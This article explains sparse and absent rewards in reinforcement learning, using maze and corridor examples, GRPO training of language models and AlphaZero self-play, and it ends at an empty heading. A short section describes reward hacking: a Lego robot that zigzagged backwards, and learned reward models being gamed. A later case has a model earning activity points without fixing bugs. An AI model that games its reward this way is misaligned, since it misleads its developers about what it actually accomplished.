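# Sparse rewards in reinforcement learning and the missing feedback signal in open-ended thinking

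## How a system learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts and receives a number, the reward, for what it did. Training adjusts the system to collect more reward. Engineers have used this method to control robots, to play backgammon and Go, and more recently to train the language models behind chatbots. The system can learn a task without being shown how to do it, but someone has to supply the reward. Because training uses the reward to change the system's behaviour, learning stalls when the reward is sparse, meaning that a program can compute it but the system almost never earns any. For the same reason, learning cannot start when the reward is absent, meaning that no available procedure scores answers by the quality people want, as with a philosophical argument.

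### A maze with an exit and a pit

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a loop between an agent, the system that acts, and an environment, the world it acts on. The agent picks an action, the environment responds with a new situation, and the agent picks again.

In a simple example, an agent moves through a three-by-three maze, starting at the bottom left. The exit is at the top right, and a pit is at the top left. Reaching the exit gives a reward of 1, and every other square, including the pit, gives 0. The state is the information the agent can use to choose an action, which here is the square it occupies. The actions are up, down, left and right, and a move into the outer wall leaves the agent where it was. An episode runs from the start until the agent reaches the exit or the pit. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and it gives each action a probability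 in each state. Before training, every action has a probability of one quarter in every state. An episode that the current policy produces is also called a rollout.

The return is the total reward that follows from a given moment, usually with later rewards counted for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent that reaches the exit in four moves has a return of 0.9³, or about 0.73, and one that takes ten moves has a return of about 0.39. Discounting therefore favours short routes. With γ = 1, both agents have a return of 1. Setting γ = 1 makes the maze example easier to follow, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same simplification.

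A value function gives the expected return from each state, assuming that the agent keeps to a particular policy from there on. In this maze, without discounting, that is just the chance of reaching the exit before the pit. For the agent that moves at random the values are:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | pit | 0.5 | exit |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Bottom | 0.4 (start) | 0.5 | 0.6 |

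The start has a value below one half because the pit is two moves away and the exit is four. Each value is the average of what the four moves lead to. From the start, going up leads to 0.3, going right to 0.5, and the two moves into the wall leave the agent at 0.4, so the average is 0.4. The square below the exit gives no reward, but its value is 0.7 because the agent often gets a reward soon after reaching it. These values are for the random policy. For an agent that always heads for the exit, all seven squares have a value of 1.

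### Raising and lowering probabilities

The advantage of an action is the expected return after taking it minus the value of the state in which the agent took it. Going right from the start has an advantage of 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.1, and going up has an advantage of −0.1. An agent that knew these advantages could improve at once, but in practice it has to estimate them from the returns that followed each action in its own attempts.

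Policy-gradient methods turn that estimate into learning. They raise the probability of each action in proportion to how much better the outcome was than expected, and lower it when the outcome was worse:

Δθ = α · Aₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers inside the policy, which in most modern systems are the weights of a neural network, and Δθ is the change to them. The term π(aₜ | sₜ) is the policy's probability for the action taken at step t, and the gradient ∇ log π is the direction of change in θ that raises this probability fastest. Aₜ is the estimated advantage and α is a step size. The update makes the action more likely next time if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The oldest method of this family, REINFORCE, waits until the episode ends and then applies the update to every action in it.

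Suppose the random agent makes two attempts. In the first, it goes right, right, up, up and reaches the exit. The return from every square it passed through is 1, so subtracting the values in the table gives the four moves advantages of +0.6, +0.5, +0.4 and +0.3. In the second, it goes up twice and falls into the pit, and those moves get −0.4 and −0.3. Suppose also that the policy holds a score for each action in each square and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. At the starting square, the first attempt raises the score for going right and the second lowers the score for going up. With a step size of 1, which is far too large for real use but makes the effect visible, one update on both attempts raises the probability of going right from 25% to 41% and lowers that of going up to 15%. Down and left, which neither attempt tried from that square, fall to 22% each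 because the four probabilities must sum to one.

The estimates are very noisy. Going right from the start has a true advantage of +0.1, but the successful attempt put it at +0.6. An agent that goes right and then wanders will reach the exit half the time and fall into the pit the other half, so its estimates will be +0.6 or −0.4, and only their average will be correct. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the central difficulty of policy gradients, because the gradient is easy to write down but hard to estimate with low variance. A single attempt also doesn't show which actions deserve the credit. If the agent had bumped into the wall twice before setting off for the exit, the update would have made bumping into the wall more likely too. Separating the useful moves from the ones that happened to accompany them is known as the credit assignment problem, and this method can solve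 it only by averaging over many attempts.

*Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) notes that subtracting an expected return, or baseline, reduces the noise (variance) in the estimate without changing its average. The average stays the same because the probabilities of the actions in a state always sum to one, so subtracting the same amount from every action's return cancels out on average.

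The same cancellation explains why an agent learns nothing when all its attempts have the same outcome. Suppose the baseline is the average return of the attempts instead of a value function. With one success and one failure, the average is 0.5, so each move in the successful attempt gets an advantage of +0.5 and each move in the failed one gets −0.5. If both attempts end in the pit, the average and every advantage are 0, and the policy doesn't change, even if one attempt came within a single move of the exit. Two successes also leave it unchanged, since 1 − 1 = 0. A learned value function only delays this. If every attempt fails, its estimate for each square falls towards 0, and another failure is then no worse than expected.

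### The contrast with supervised learning

In supervised learning, every training example includes its correct answer. For the maze, a teacher would list squares with the right move beside each one. The update for each square is almost the same as the formula above, but it raises log π for the teacher's move and omits the advantage, because the move is known to be right. Reinforcement learning uses the agent's own action instead of the teacher's, and uses the advantage in place of the knowledge that the action was good.

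That substitution loses a lot of information. A fall into the pit lowers the probability of the moves that led there, but it does not identify a better move. If the policy never moves right from the starting position, the agent cannot learn from reward what lies that way, whereas a supervised learner would have the answer in its list. A reinforcement learner therefore needs exploration, which means trying actions with unknown results to find reward. The random agent explores automatically. As training concentrates its policy on a few favoured moves, it explores less, and it can settle on a mediocre route before finding a good one.

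Learning from reward is worth the extra trouble when no teacher can list the correct moves, or when the best available teacher is not very good. An agent that learns only from a teacher's moves has no reason to prefer a better move that the teacher never made, while an agent that learns from reward is not limited by a teacher's skill.

### How language models fit the scheme

A language model is a neural network that reads text and gives a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. The model's first stage of training, pretraining, resembles supervised learning. At each position in a huge body of text, the training program adjusts the network to make the token that really came next more probable. The text supplies the correct answers, nearly a thousand of them in a document of a thousand tokens. No person has to label anything, so Murphy classes this as self-supervised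 learning. The model learns to continue text the way people do, including the mistakes they make.

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and uses the pretrained network as the starting policy. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) describes how this corresponds to the maze. The state is the question plus all the tokens the model has written so far. The action is the next token, and the new state is the old one with that token added. A rollout is one complete written answer. In the common "outcome-only" setup, every token gets a reward of 0 except the last, which gets the score for the whole answer. A thousand-token answer therefore provides one number to learn from, compared with about a thousand targets from a pretraining document of the same length.

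The score can come from a verifier, a procedure that checks an answer, for example by comparing it with an answer key or running tests on a computer program. Where no such check exists, developers can use a judge, either a person or another model.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives an unusually plain example. The company's researchers started with a pretrained model and skipped the usual intermediate stage, in which a model imitates worked solutions. The model wrote 16 answers to each question in mathematics, coding or logic. A program rewarded correct answers, comparing final answers in mathematics with the known solutions and running code against prepared test cases. A second reward, of equal weight, went to answers that put their reasoning and conclusion between the required markers, but neither reward depended on how the model reasoned.

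The researchers then computed each answer's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the 16 answers from its own reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. Counting correctness alone, if 8 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If only one is right, it gets about +3.9 and the others about −0.26 each, so a single success on a hard question strongly affects the update. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a sound step in a solution that ends badly is penalized along with the rest. To keep a batch of noisy estimates from badly damaging the policy, the researchers capped how much any one update can benefit from changing a probability and added a small penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

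The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 updates, each using 512 answers. Its answers also grew much longer and began to include checks of earlier steps and attempts at alternative approaches, although neither was directly rewarded. The result is good evidence that feedback on only whether answers are right or wrong can greatly improve a pretrained model. It is weaker evidence of what the reward can do by itself, because a model that starts at 15.6% already produces plenty of correct answers to reinforce.

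As in the maze, groups with uniform outcomes are useless. When all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, the standard deviation is zero and the formula would divide by it. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations then set the advantages to 0, so the question produces no reward-driven change to the model. The problem gets worse as training succeeds, because the model answers more and more questions correctly every time. *DAPO* (2025) therefore discards such questions and keeps drawing new ones until the batch contains only questions with mixed results. Training with this filter reached the same performance sooner. However, the model still learns nothing from the questions it always fails, which are the ones it could learn the most from.

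### Reward hacking

Everything so far assumes that a higher score means better performance. That assumption fails in reward hacking, where a system raises its score without doing what its designers wanted the score to measure. In an experiment published in 2004, researchers rewarded a small Lego robot for staying on a marked path. The robot could move forward, left or right, and they expected it to follow the path around its bends. Instead, it learned to zigzag slowly backwards, travelling up and down the first straight stretch indefinitely. The learning algorithm had worked correctly, since the robot was rewarded for staying on the path. The researchers had to add a reward for moving forward.

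DeepSeek's researchers chose rule-based checks partly to avoid reward hacking. They had observed that neural networks trained to score answers were open to it in large training runs, so they didn't use them for reasoning problems. They did use such a network to score helpfulness on general requests, which had no rule to apply, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in that stage, because they found that more training against its scores could lead to reward hacking.

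## When a reward is sparse, delayed, misleading or absent

Several problems with a reward can stall a learner, and each needs a different remedy. A reward is sparse if it can be computed but is almost never earned, and absent if there is no procedure to compute it. It is delayed if it arrives long after the action that caused it, noisy if the same behaviour earns different amounts by chance, and deceptive if early rewards lead away from the goal. A task can have several of these problems at once.

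### Telling the conditions apart

Researchers often confuse sparse rewards with delayed ones, as Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. When a reward is delayed, the learner's actions may affect the outcome of every attempt, though the effect comes late. When it is sparse, most actions make no difference, because nearly every attempt ends the same way. Someone guessing the combination of a lock faces a sparse reward, since almost every guess fails, even though they find out at once whether each one is right. For a farmer who harvests every year, months after sowing, the reward is delayed but not sparse.

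Deep Sea, a test in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019), has a deceptive reward. The agent descends a grid one row at a time, moving left or right at each step. Only an agent that moves right every time gets the reward of 1, but each move right carries a penalty of 0.01 divided by the number of rows, or 0.0005 with 20 rows. If the agent moves right first and at random afterwards, it has one chance in 524,288 of getting the big reward, which is worth about 0.000002 on average. The penalty for that first move is about 260 times as large. More random practice would only confirm that moving right is a bad idea, because it does lower the average total reward of an agent that otherwise moves at random.

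Practice does help when the reward is noisy. *Automatic tuning of hyper-parameters of reinforcement learning algorithms using Bayesian optimization* (2021) describes a variant in which the environment adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the final reward. A true reward of 1 then comes out below zero about one time in six, but the average of 100 readings will usually be within 0.2 of the true value.

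Deception also differs from the flaw behind reward hacking. In Deep Sea, the intended behaviour still earns the most reward, 0.99 compared with 0 for always going left. But the Lego robot that zigzagged on its first straight stretch lost no reward by doing so.

A reward can be sparse in practice even when it is nonzero at every step, as in Mountain Car, a standard test problem. A car in a valley has to reach the top of the right-hand hill, but its engine is too weak to climb straight up, so it must first back up the left-hand slope to gain speed. In the standard version, the car receives −1 at every time step until it arrives. If attempts stop after 200 steps, every failure totals −200, so the learner can't use the totals to rank one failure above another. If the designer instead rewards the car for being close to the goal, the reward becomes deceptive, because the car has to drive away from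 the goal first.

Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021) make the same point in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that adding a constant to every reward in a sparse task removes the zeros but tells the learner nothing more about which action is better. This holds when every attempt has the same length. In a maze, where reaching the exit ends the attempt, a bonus for every step would reward the agent for delaying its exit.

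In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari platform game, the player scores nothing until the character has climbed down ladders, dodged a rolling skull and picked up a key. A program that presses buttons at random almost never gets that far, so the reward is sparse. Some of the reward is also delayed, because opening a locked door earns points only if the character picked up a key earlier. The game does provide a reward, though, because its score counter works perfectly, and programs built to seek out new places have outscored expert human players.

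When the task is to write a good new argument about free will, the reward is absent. A program can count the words or check the spelling, but no available procedure scores the quality of the argument. This differs from a sparse reward, which a good enough essay would eventually earn.

### A corridor with twenty pairs of doors

A simple example shows how many attempts an agent can need to find a sparse reward. An agent moves through a corridor of 20 steps with two doors at each step. One door leads on, and the other ends the attempt with a reward of 0. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it chooses correctly all 20 times. If it chooses at random, it succeeds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or once in 1,048,576 attempts on average. It needs about 727,000 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, and ten more steps would multiply that number by 1,024.

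The same calculation gives the amount of information in the reward. One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its pass-or-fail result carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits.

The outcome of an attempt that succeeds with probability p provides at most 1 bit of information on average, when p is one half. In the corridor the average is about 0.00002 bits, so the agent needs about 49,000 attempts to get as much information as one coin toss provides. A failure provides only about 0.0000014 bits, because the agent could have predicted it, while a success provides 20 bits, exactly enough to identify one route among 1,048,576.

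Sparse and absent rewards need separate treatment because extra computing power can, at least in principle, overcome sparsity but can't supply an absent reward. In the corridor, an agent that makes 1,048,576 random attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, and the program that computes the reward will register it. A model that writes as many essays about free will might produce a brilliant one, but without a scoring procedure the training program can't identify it.

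### Exploration and credit assignment

Sparse rewards usually make both exploration and credit assignment hard, but either difficulty can occur alone.

In the corridor, exploration almost never finds the reward, but credit assignment is trivial. All 20 choices were necessary to reach it, so an update that makes them all more likely is correct.

Suppose instead that only the first choice matters, but the agent still walks through 19 more doors before it learns the result. Pignatelli and colleagues use a small example of this kind. An agent that chooses at random now succeeds half the time, so exploration is easy. But a policy-gradient update after each success also reinforces 19 choices that didn't affect the result. Ten attempts are usually enough to identify the choice that matters, because there is only about a 4% chance that any of the other 19 separates the successes from the failures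 as cleanly. The basic update changes all 20 probabilities every time without making this comparison, and relies on the errors cancelling out later.

Many methods give more credit to recent actions, which would make matters worse here. Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish this kind of delay, in which nothing after the decisive action matters, from a chain of necessary steps, such as fetching a key and later opening a door with it. Recency is a poor guide to credit in the corridor of irrelevant doors, but when the agent still has to find and open the right door, actions close to the reward do deserve some credit. They also describe a problem that can arise without a long delay, when many routes lead to the goal. No single decision is then necessary, so the credit spreads thinly over many decisions.

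Language models face a severe form of the credit assignment problem because their attempts are so long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, cites a software-repair setup in which an average attempt took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. A turn is one message or command from the model and the reply to it. If every token shares one advantage, as in DeepSeek-R1's training, a mistake on the third turn lowers the probability of dozens of good later commands.

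More records of past attempts don't always help. Suppose an agent repairs a fault by restarting a server on some days and clearing a cache on others. Its choice depends on something missing from the log, and the repair always works. Restarting might have worked every day, while clearing the cache would have failed on the days when the agent restarted, or the reverse might be true. The log is consistent with both possibilities because it never records what happens when the agent tries the other remedy on the same day. Zhang gives a formal version of this argument and describes a solution, which is to restore the exact situation, try the other action and compare the results. This is easy in a simulated game but often impossible on a live website.

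### Why sparsity depends on the learner

Whether a reward is sparse depends on the learner as well as the task. Suppose an agent in the same corridor, with the same reward, remembers which door ended each attempt and never chooses it again. It can make at most 20 mistakes, so it gets through within 21 attempts.

Experiments with Deep Sea support this. Osband and colleagues gave three learning algorithms 10,000 attempts at each of a series of grids with 10 to 50 rows. Two, DQN and A2C, explored mainly by adding randomness to their moves, and they did badly as the grids grew. The third, Bootstrapped DQN, keeps several estimates of which actions are good and follows one of them through a whole attempt. It did well on the larger grids, even though random play on 50 rows would succeed only about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. These algorithms are now old, but the problem remains for language models, whose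 standard training also explores by sampling at random from the current policy.

Arumugam and colleagues define sparsity relative to the learner. They measure how much information an action carries about the return that follows, averaged over the situations the agent visits. They call a task "information-sparse" if that amount is tiny for every policy the learner might start with. For a random beginner in the corridor, the choice at the first step carries about a millionth of a bit of information about the result. The choice at the last step carries a full bit, but the beginner gets there only once in 524,288 attempts.

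Pignatelli and colleagues adapt this definition by taking the highest value over all policies instead of only the starting ones. This makes sparsity a property of the task alone, and the corridor no longer counts as sparse, because an agent that knows the first 19 doors and guesses at the last one gets a full bit from every attempt. But a new learner doesn't know those doors, so the original definition is the better guide to whether training will get started.

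The task still matters. Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi, in *An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning*, stress that environments with sparse rewards differ in features that strongly affect learning. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a video-generating model to imitate solutions to three kinds of puzzle before starting reinforcement learning. After the imitation training, the same model solved 66.1% of mazes, but only 2.4% of FlowFree puzzles, which involve joining coloured dots with paths that don't cross, and 2.9% of Sokoban puzzles, which involve pushing boxes onto targets. A pass-or-fail reward would have been plentiful in the mazes and sparse in the other two, so the researchers also scored partial solutions.

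### Groups in which every answer fails

The calculation that DeepSeek's researchers used for their advantages has a name, group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. As a formula, the advantage of answer i in its group is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

A group of answers provides no learning signal when all its rewards are equal. If each of G answers succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that they all fail or all succeed is (1 − p)ᴳ + pᴳ.

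| Success rate | Uniform groups, 8 answers each | Uniform groups, 64 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,048,576 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 4% |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | almost none |

If each group has eight answers and the success rate is 1%, about 92% of groups contain no success. At a 50% success rate, fewer than 1% of groups are all successes or all failures. Larger groups help when success is uncommon, but they take proportionally more computing time, and they hardly help when success is as rare as in the corridor.

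In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about a billion parameters on 200 short Python problems from the MBPP collection. The model wrote a group of four answers to each problem. Over the run, 83% of the answers earned zero, and 74% of the groups gave no signal. Training stalled for about 600 steps before accuracy on the training problems began to rise, eventually reaching about 40%.

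If every answer had succeeded with the same 17% probability, only about 47% of groups would have been uniform. In fact 74% were, so the successes must have been clustered on the easier problems or in the later part of the run. An average success rate can therefore make training look healthier than it is.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a harder case, in which a 14-billion-parameter model was trained on about 280 tasks from SWE-bench. Each task requires fixing a real bug in a software project, and the project's own tests check the fix. In the first run, the model's output shrank to about four tokens within 30 steps. After five rounds of changes, training ran stably for 146 steps, but the model didn't learn to fix more bugs. Only about 5% of its attempts passed any test, and its average reward was 0.181 at the end, compared with 0.196 at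 step 16. The reward included points for activity such as running commands, so the model could earn some reward without fixing anything.

Verma mainly blames the sparse reward, but also lists the small number of tasks, the model's limited ability and the difficulty of crediting individual turns. One series of runs can't separate these causes, but it does show that preventing a collapse is not enough to make a model learn. Much stronger models now solve most of the tasks in the benchmark's standard version, so the same tests would give them plenty of successes to learn from.

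A model can still learn when most training steps show zero reward. Verma nearly stopped training a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics because 70% of the steps showed zero reward, but the model was learning steadily from the other steps, which contained mixed groups. In another project, the reward was exactly zero for all 156 steps, so the model had nothing to learn from. Learning depends on whether some groups are mixed, which the average reward alone doesn't show.

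### Does every goal have a reward?

In all these cases, someone was able to write down a reward. In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a numerical reward. In 2021 David Silver, Sutton and two co-authors made the related claim that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. If the reward hypothesis is right, there should be a reward for good philosophy too.

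The standard form of reward depends only on the current situation and action, not on what happened earlier. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward of this kind. Suppose an agent passes through two rooms, presses a red or a blue button in each, and should press different colours in the two rooms. Red then blue must score as highly as blue then red, and both must score higher than red–red and blue–blue. But the two good sequences together contain the same four room-and-button pairs as the two bad ones, so their combined reward is the same and the good ones can't both score higher. The problem disappears if the situation includes a record of the first button pressed.

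Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when a reward of this kind exists. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles that lead to one history or another. A matching reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
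- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same experience before two different futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ, which depends only on that experience and acts as the discount factor.

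Completeness is the most doubtful of these for open-ended work. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that it rules out goals involving values that people can't compare, and some philosophers think happiness and justice are such values. Being unable to compare two things is different from finding them equally good. If two essays are equally good, a slight improvement to one makes it better than the other. But if one is original but careless and the other is careful but dull, a reader may fix a small error in the first and still be unable to rank them. A single number forces a ranking anyway. Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that a coherent goal has to settle such cases somehow. Bowling and colleagues also don't claim that all goals meet their conditions.

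Even if all five axioms hold, the theorem doesn't show how to compute the reward, because it takes the preferences as given. Bowling and colleagues do provide an algorithm that constructs the reward. It sorts outcomes from worst to best, then finds the odds at which a gamble between the worst and best is as good as each outcome in between. Every stage requires judging whether one option is at least as good as another. A program can do this for the corridor, but there is no reliable way to do it for two essays about free will.

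The algorithm from Abel and colleagues has a similar requirement. It can construct a reward from a list of acceptable policies, but for the corridor that list would have to contain the correct route, and a designer who already knew the route wouldn't need the agent to search for it.

The number of possible outcomes is another obstacle. If the quality of an essay depends on the whole text, every possible essay is a separate outcome. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different essays of 1,000 tokens. Even a philosopher who could compare any two of them could judge only a tiny sample, and a training program would have to estimate the rest.

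## Why board games can be learned from wins and losses alone

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that started from random moves, used no human games and became stronger at Go than any human player. It did this even though Go, judged by how rarely a reward arrives, looks almost as hopeless as the corridor with twenty pairs of doors. A game lasts some 200 moves, and only the final result earns a reward. Go also has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many for any program to try.

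This was possible because the reward in Go is delayed but not sparse. When a program plays a copy of itself, one side wins and the other loses, however badly both play. Each side is about equally likely to win, so the result carries close to one bit of information, far more than a random attempt in the corridor.

### What the rules and the opponent provide

Every finished game of Go can be scored as a win or a loss if the scoring rules are chosen carefully. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain that the scoring that human players use gives no definite result if a game stops before the players have settled the borders of their territory. They therefore trained AlphaGo Zero with Tromp–Taylor scoring, which a computer can apply to any position. Without such a rule, some games would have had no reward unless someone judged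 them.

The rules also determine which position follows each move, so a computer can simulate the game perfectly and quickly. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years. Without a simulator, a program has to collect its experience in the real world, where there may not be enough of it. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) gives the example of a program learning to trade in a financial market with only a fixed amount of historical data.

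A program can restart a board game as often as it needs to, each time from an empty board. In the middle of a game, it can also try a move, follow its consequences, then go back and try another move from the same position. The log of server repairs lacked this kind of comparison. If the program couldn't go back, it would still find out that it had lost, but not whether a different move would have saved the game.

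Every game also has to end. AlphaGo Zero's games stopped after at most 722 moves, twice the number of points on the board. Backgammon has no such limit, but even random games end because of the dice and the forward movement of the pieces. At first, Tesauro's program played games of several hundred or several thousand moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal human play. He warned that in a game without dice, two random players might repeat the same cycle of moves forever, and the learner would never receive a reward.

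Finally, self-play provides an opponent of equal strength at every stage of training. It automatically produces a curriculum, which is a sequence of tasks that get harder as the learner improves. A beginner's reward would be sparse against a world champion. Even a 1% chance of winning gives only 0.08 bits of information per game, and a random player's chance is far smaller. A champion who played only beginners would learn just as little, because it would always win.

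In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) trained backgammon programs against different opponents. A program trained against a fixed weak opponent learned quickly, then slowed down as it began to win most games. One trained against a fixed strong opponent learned very slowly until its chance of winning approached 50%. A program that played against itself did better than all those with fixed opponents.

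### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero is a more general version of AlphaGo Zero that DeepMind applied to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, describe a cycle that begins with a neural network:

(p, v) = f(s)

The network takes a position s and outputs a list p of probabilities for the possible moves and a number v. The number predicts the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Both outputs are meaningless at the start of training.

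Before each move, the program uses the network to search ahead. It runs 800 simulations in training, each of which starts at the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search hasn't examined before. At every step along the way, the simulation takes the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √(visits to the position) / (1 + visits to the move).

Q is the average result of earlier simulations that played the move, P is the probability the network assigns to it, and c sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for moves with a high P and shrinks as the search visits them, so the search shifts toward moves with good results. At the end of each simulated line of play, the network estimates the new position's value, or the rules give the true result if the game is over. The program then updates Q for every move that led there.

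The search usually finds better moves than the network alone. Suppose the network gives three chess moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, but the first one loses a piece three moves later. Once the search reaches that loss, it visits the second move more often. Out of 800 visits, 160 might go to the first move, 600 to the second and 40 to the third, which gives search probabilities of 20%, 75% and 5%.

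The program plays both sides of the game in this way, choosing moves in proportion to their visits and adding some random noise to the network's probabilities so that it also tries unfamiliar moves. When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. The training program then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce this quantity, called the loss, for positions from recent games:

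loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c′‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in the predicted result. In the second, π stands for the search probabilities. This term is smallest when the network's probabilities match π, so minimizing it in the example moves the network's probabilities from 60%, 30% and 10% towards 20%, 75% and 5%. The last term keeps the weights small. The improved network guides the next search, which finds still better moves for the network to copy.

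AlphaZero handles credit assignment differently from REINFORCE, which would make every move by the winner more likely, including blunders. AlphaZero uses the final result to train only the prediction v, and it trains the move probabilities on the results of the search. A blunder can therefore become less likely even if the program wins the game. The search provides a training target for every position, as labels do in supervised learning. The results of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games contain at most 4.9 million bits of information, or about 0.6 megabytes. The search added far more detail by applying the rules to positions that never arose in the games.

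The true results keep the cycle from just confirming the network's own errors. Near the end of a game, the search reaches finished positions, so the network can learn to judge the positions just before them. The search can then use these judgements to evaluate earlier positions.

AlphaGo Zero's ratings show how much the search contributes. A larger version, trained for 40 days, was rated 3,055 when it played the move its network gave the highest probability, without searching, and 5,185 when it searched. On this scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games.

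| Program | Training time | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3 days | AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 | 100 wins, 0 losses |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger version (Go) | 40 days | AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 | 89 wins, 11 losses |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 9 hours | Stockfish, a leading chess program | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| AlphaZero (shogi) | 12 hours | Elmo, a leading shogi program | won 91.2% of games |
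| AlphaZero (Go) | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero, 3-day version | won 61% of games |

The larger version of AlphaGo Zero played 29 million training games. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess and 24 million of shogi, according to an earlier version of its paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). The short training times depended on 5,000 specialised chips that generated the games. KataGo, a later open-source Go program, greatly reduced the computing needed for such training.

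DeepMind's researchers also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts at Go. It predicted the experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. Learning from wins and losses therefore produced a stronger player than copying people did.

### How much did backgammon help?

Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, had shown in the early 1990s that self-play could work. It contains a small neural network that estimates the expected result of a position, and it plays the move that leads to the best estimate. After each move, the training program changes the network's weights w. In its simplest form, the change is

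Δw = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) ∇Yₜ

where Yₜ is the estimate at step t. Each estimate moves towards the next one, and the last moves towards the actual result. Over many games, information about who won passes back from the final positions to the opening. The full method also corrects estimates from further back in the same game, by amounts that shrink with distance.

A network that took only the raw board position as input and trained on 200,000 games matched Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. Adding hand-designed features made it much stronger. TD-Gammon 2.1 lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point. Its evaluations also led top players to abandon an opening move they had favoured for about 30 years. Backgammon programs have since overtaken the best human players.

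Pollack and Blair (1996), in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, argued that this success owed less to the learning algorithm than to self-play and the game itself. They tested this with a much cruder algorithm. They started with a champion network whose 3,980 weights were all zero. In each round, they added random noise to the champion's weights to make a challenger and played the two against each other. If the challenger won at least three games out of four, or by a clearer margin later in training, they moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's. After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences.

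Pollack and Blair attributed this to backgammon's reversals. As long as the two sides' pieces can still block or hit each other, each player's chance of winning usually stays between about 15% and 85%, so an early blunder rarely makes the rest of the game useless for learning. The dice also keep two copies of a program from repeating the same narrow set of games, and because backgammon has no draws, the copies can't settle into a safe stalemate.

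Tesauro disputed the comparison with his own results. In *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (Tesauro, 1998), he reported that his 1992 network with the same number of hidden units won nearly 56% of its games against Pubeval. He estimated the gap at 400 to 550 rating points, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one. He suspected that the random changes had found only rules that give each feature of a position a fixed value, regardless of the rest of the board. Even a crude method does seem able to reach a decent level at backgammon, but a better algorithm clearly made a large difference.

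AlphaZero later showed that dice aren't essential by learning chess, shogi and Go, which have none. Its designers had to supply the variety by adding noise to the search. Tesauro had predicted in 1995 that games without dice would need something like this.

### Puzzles with no opponent

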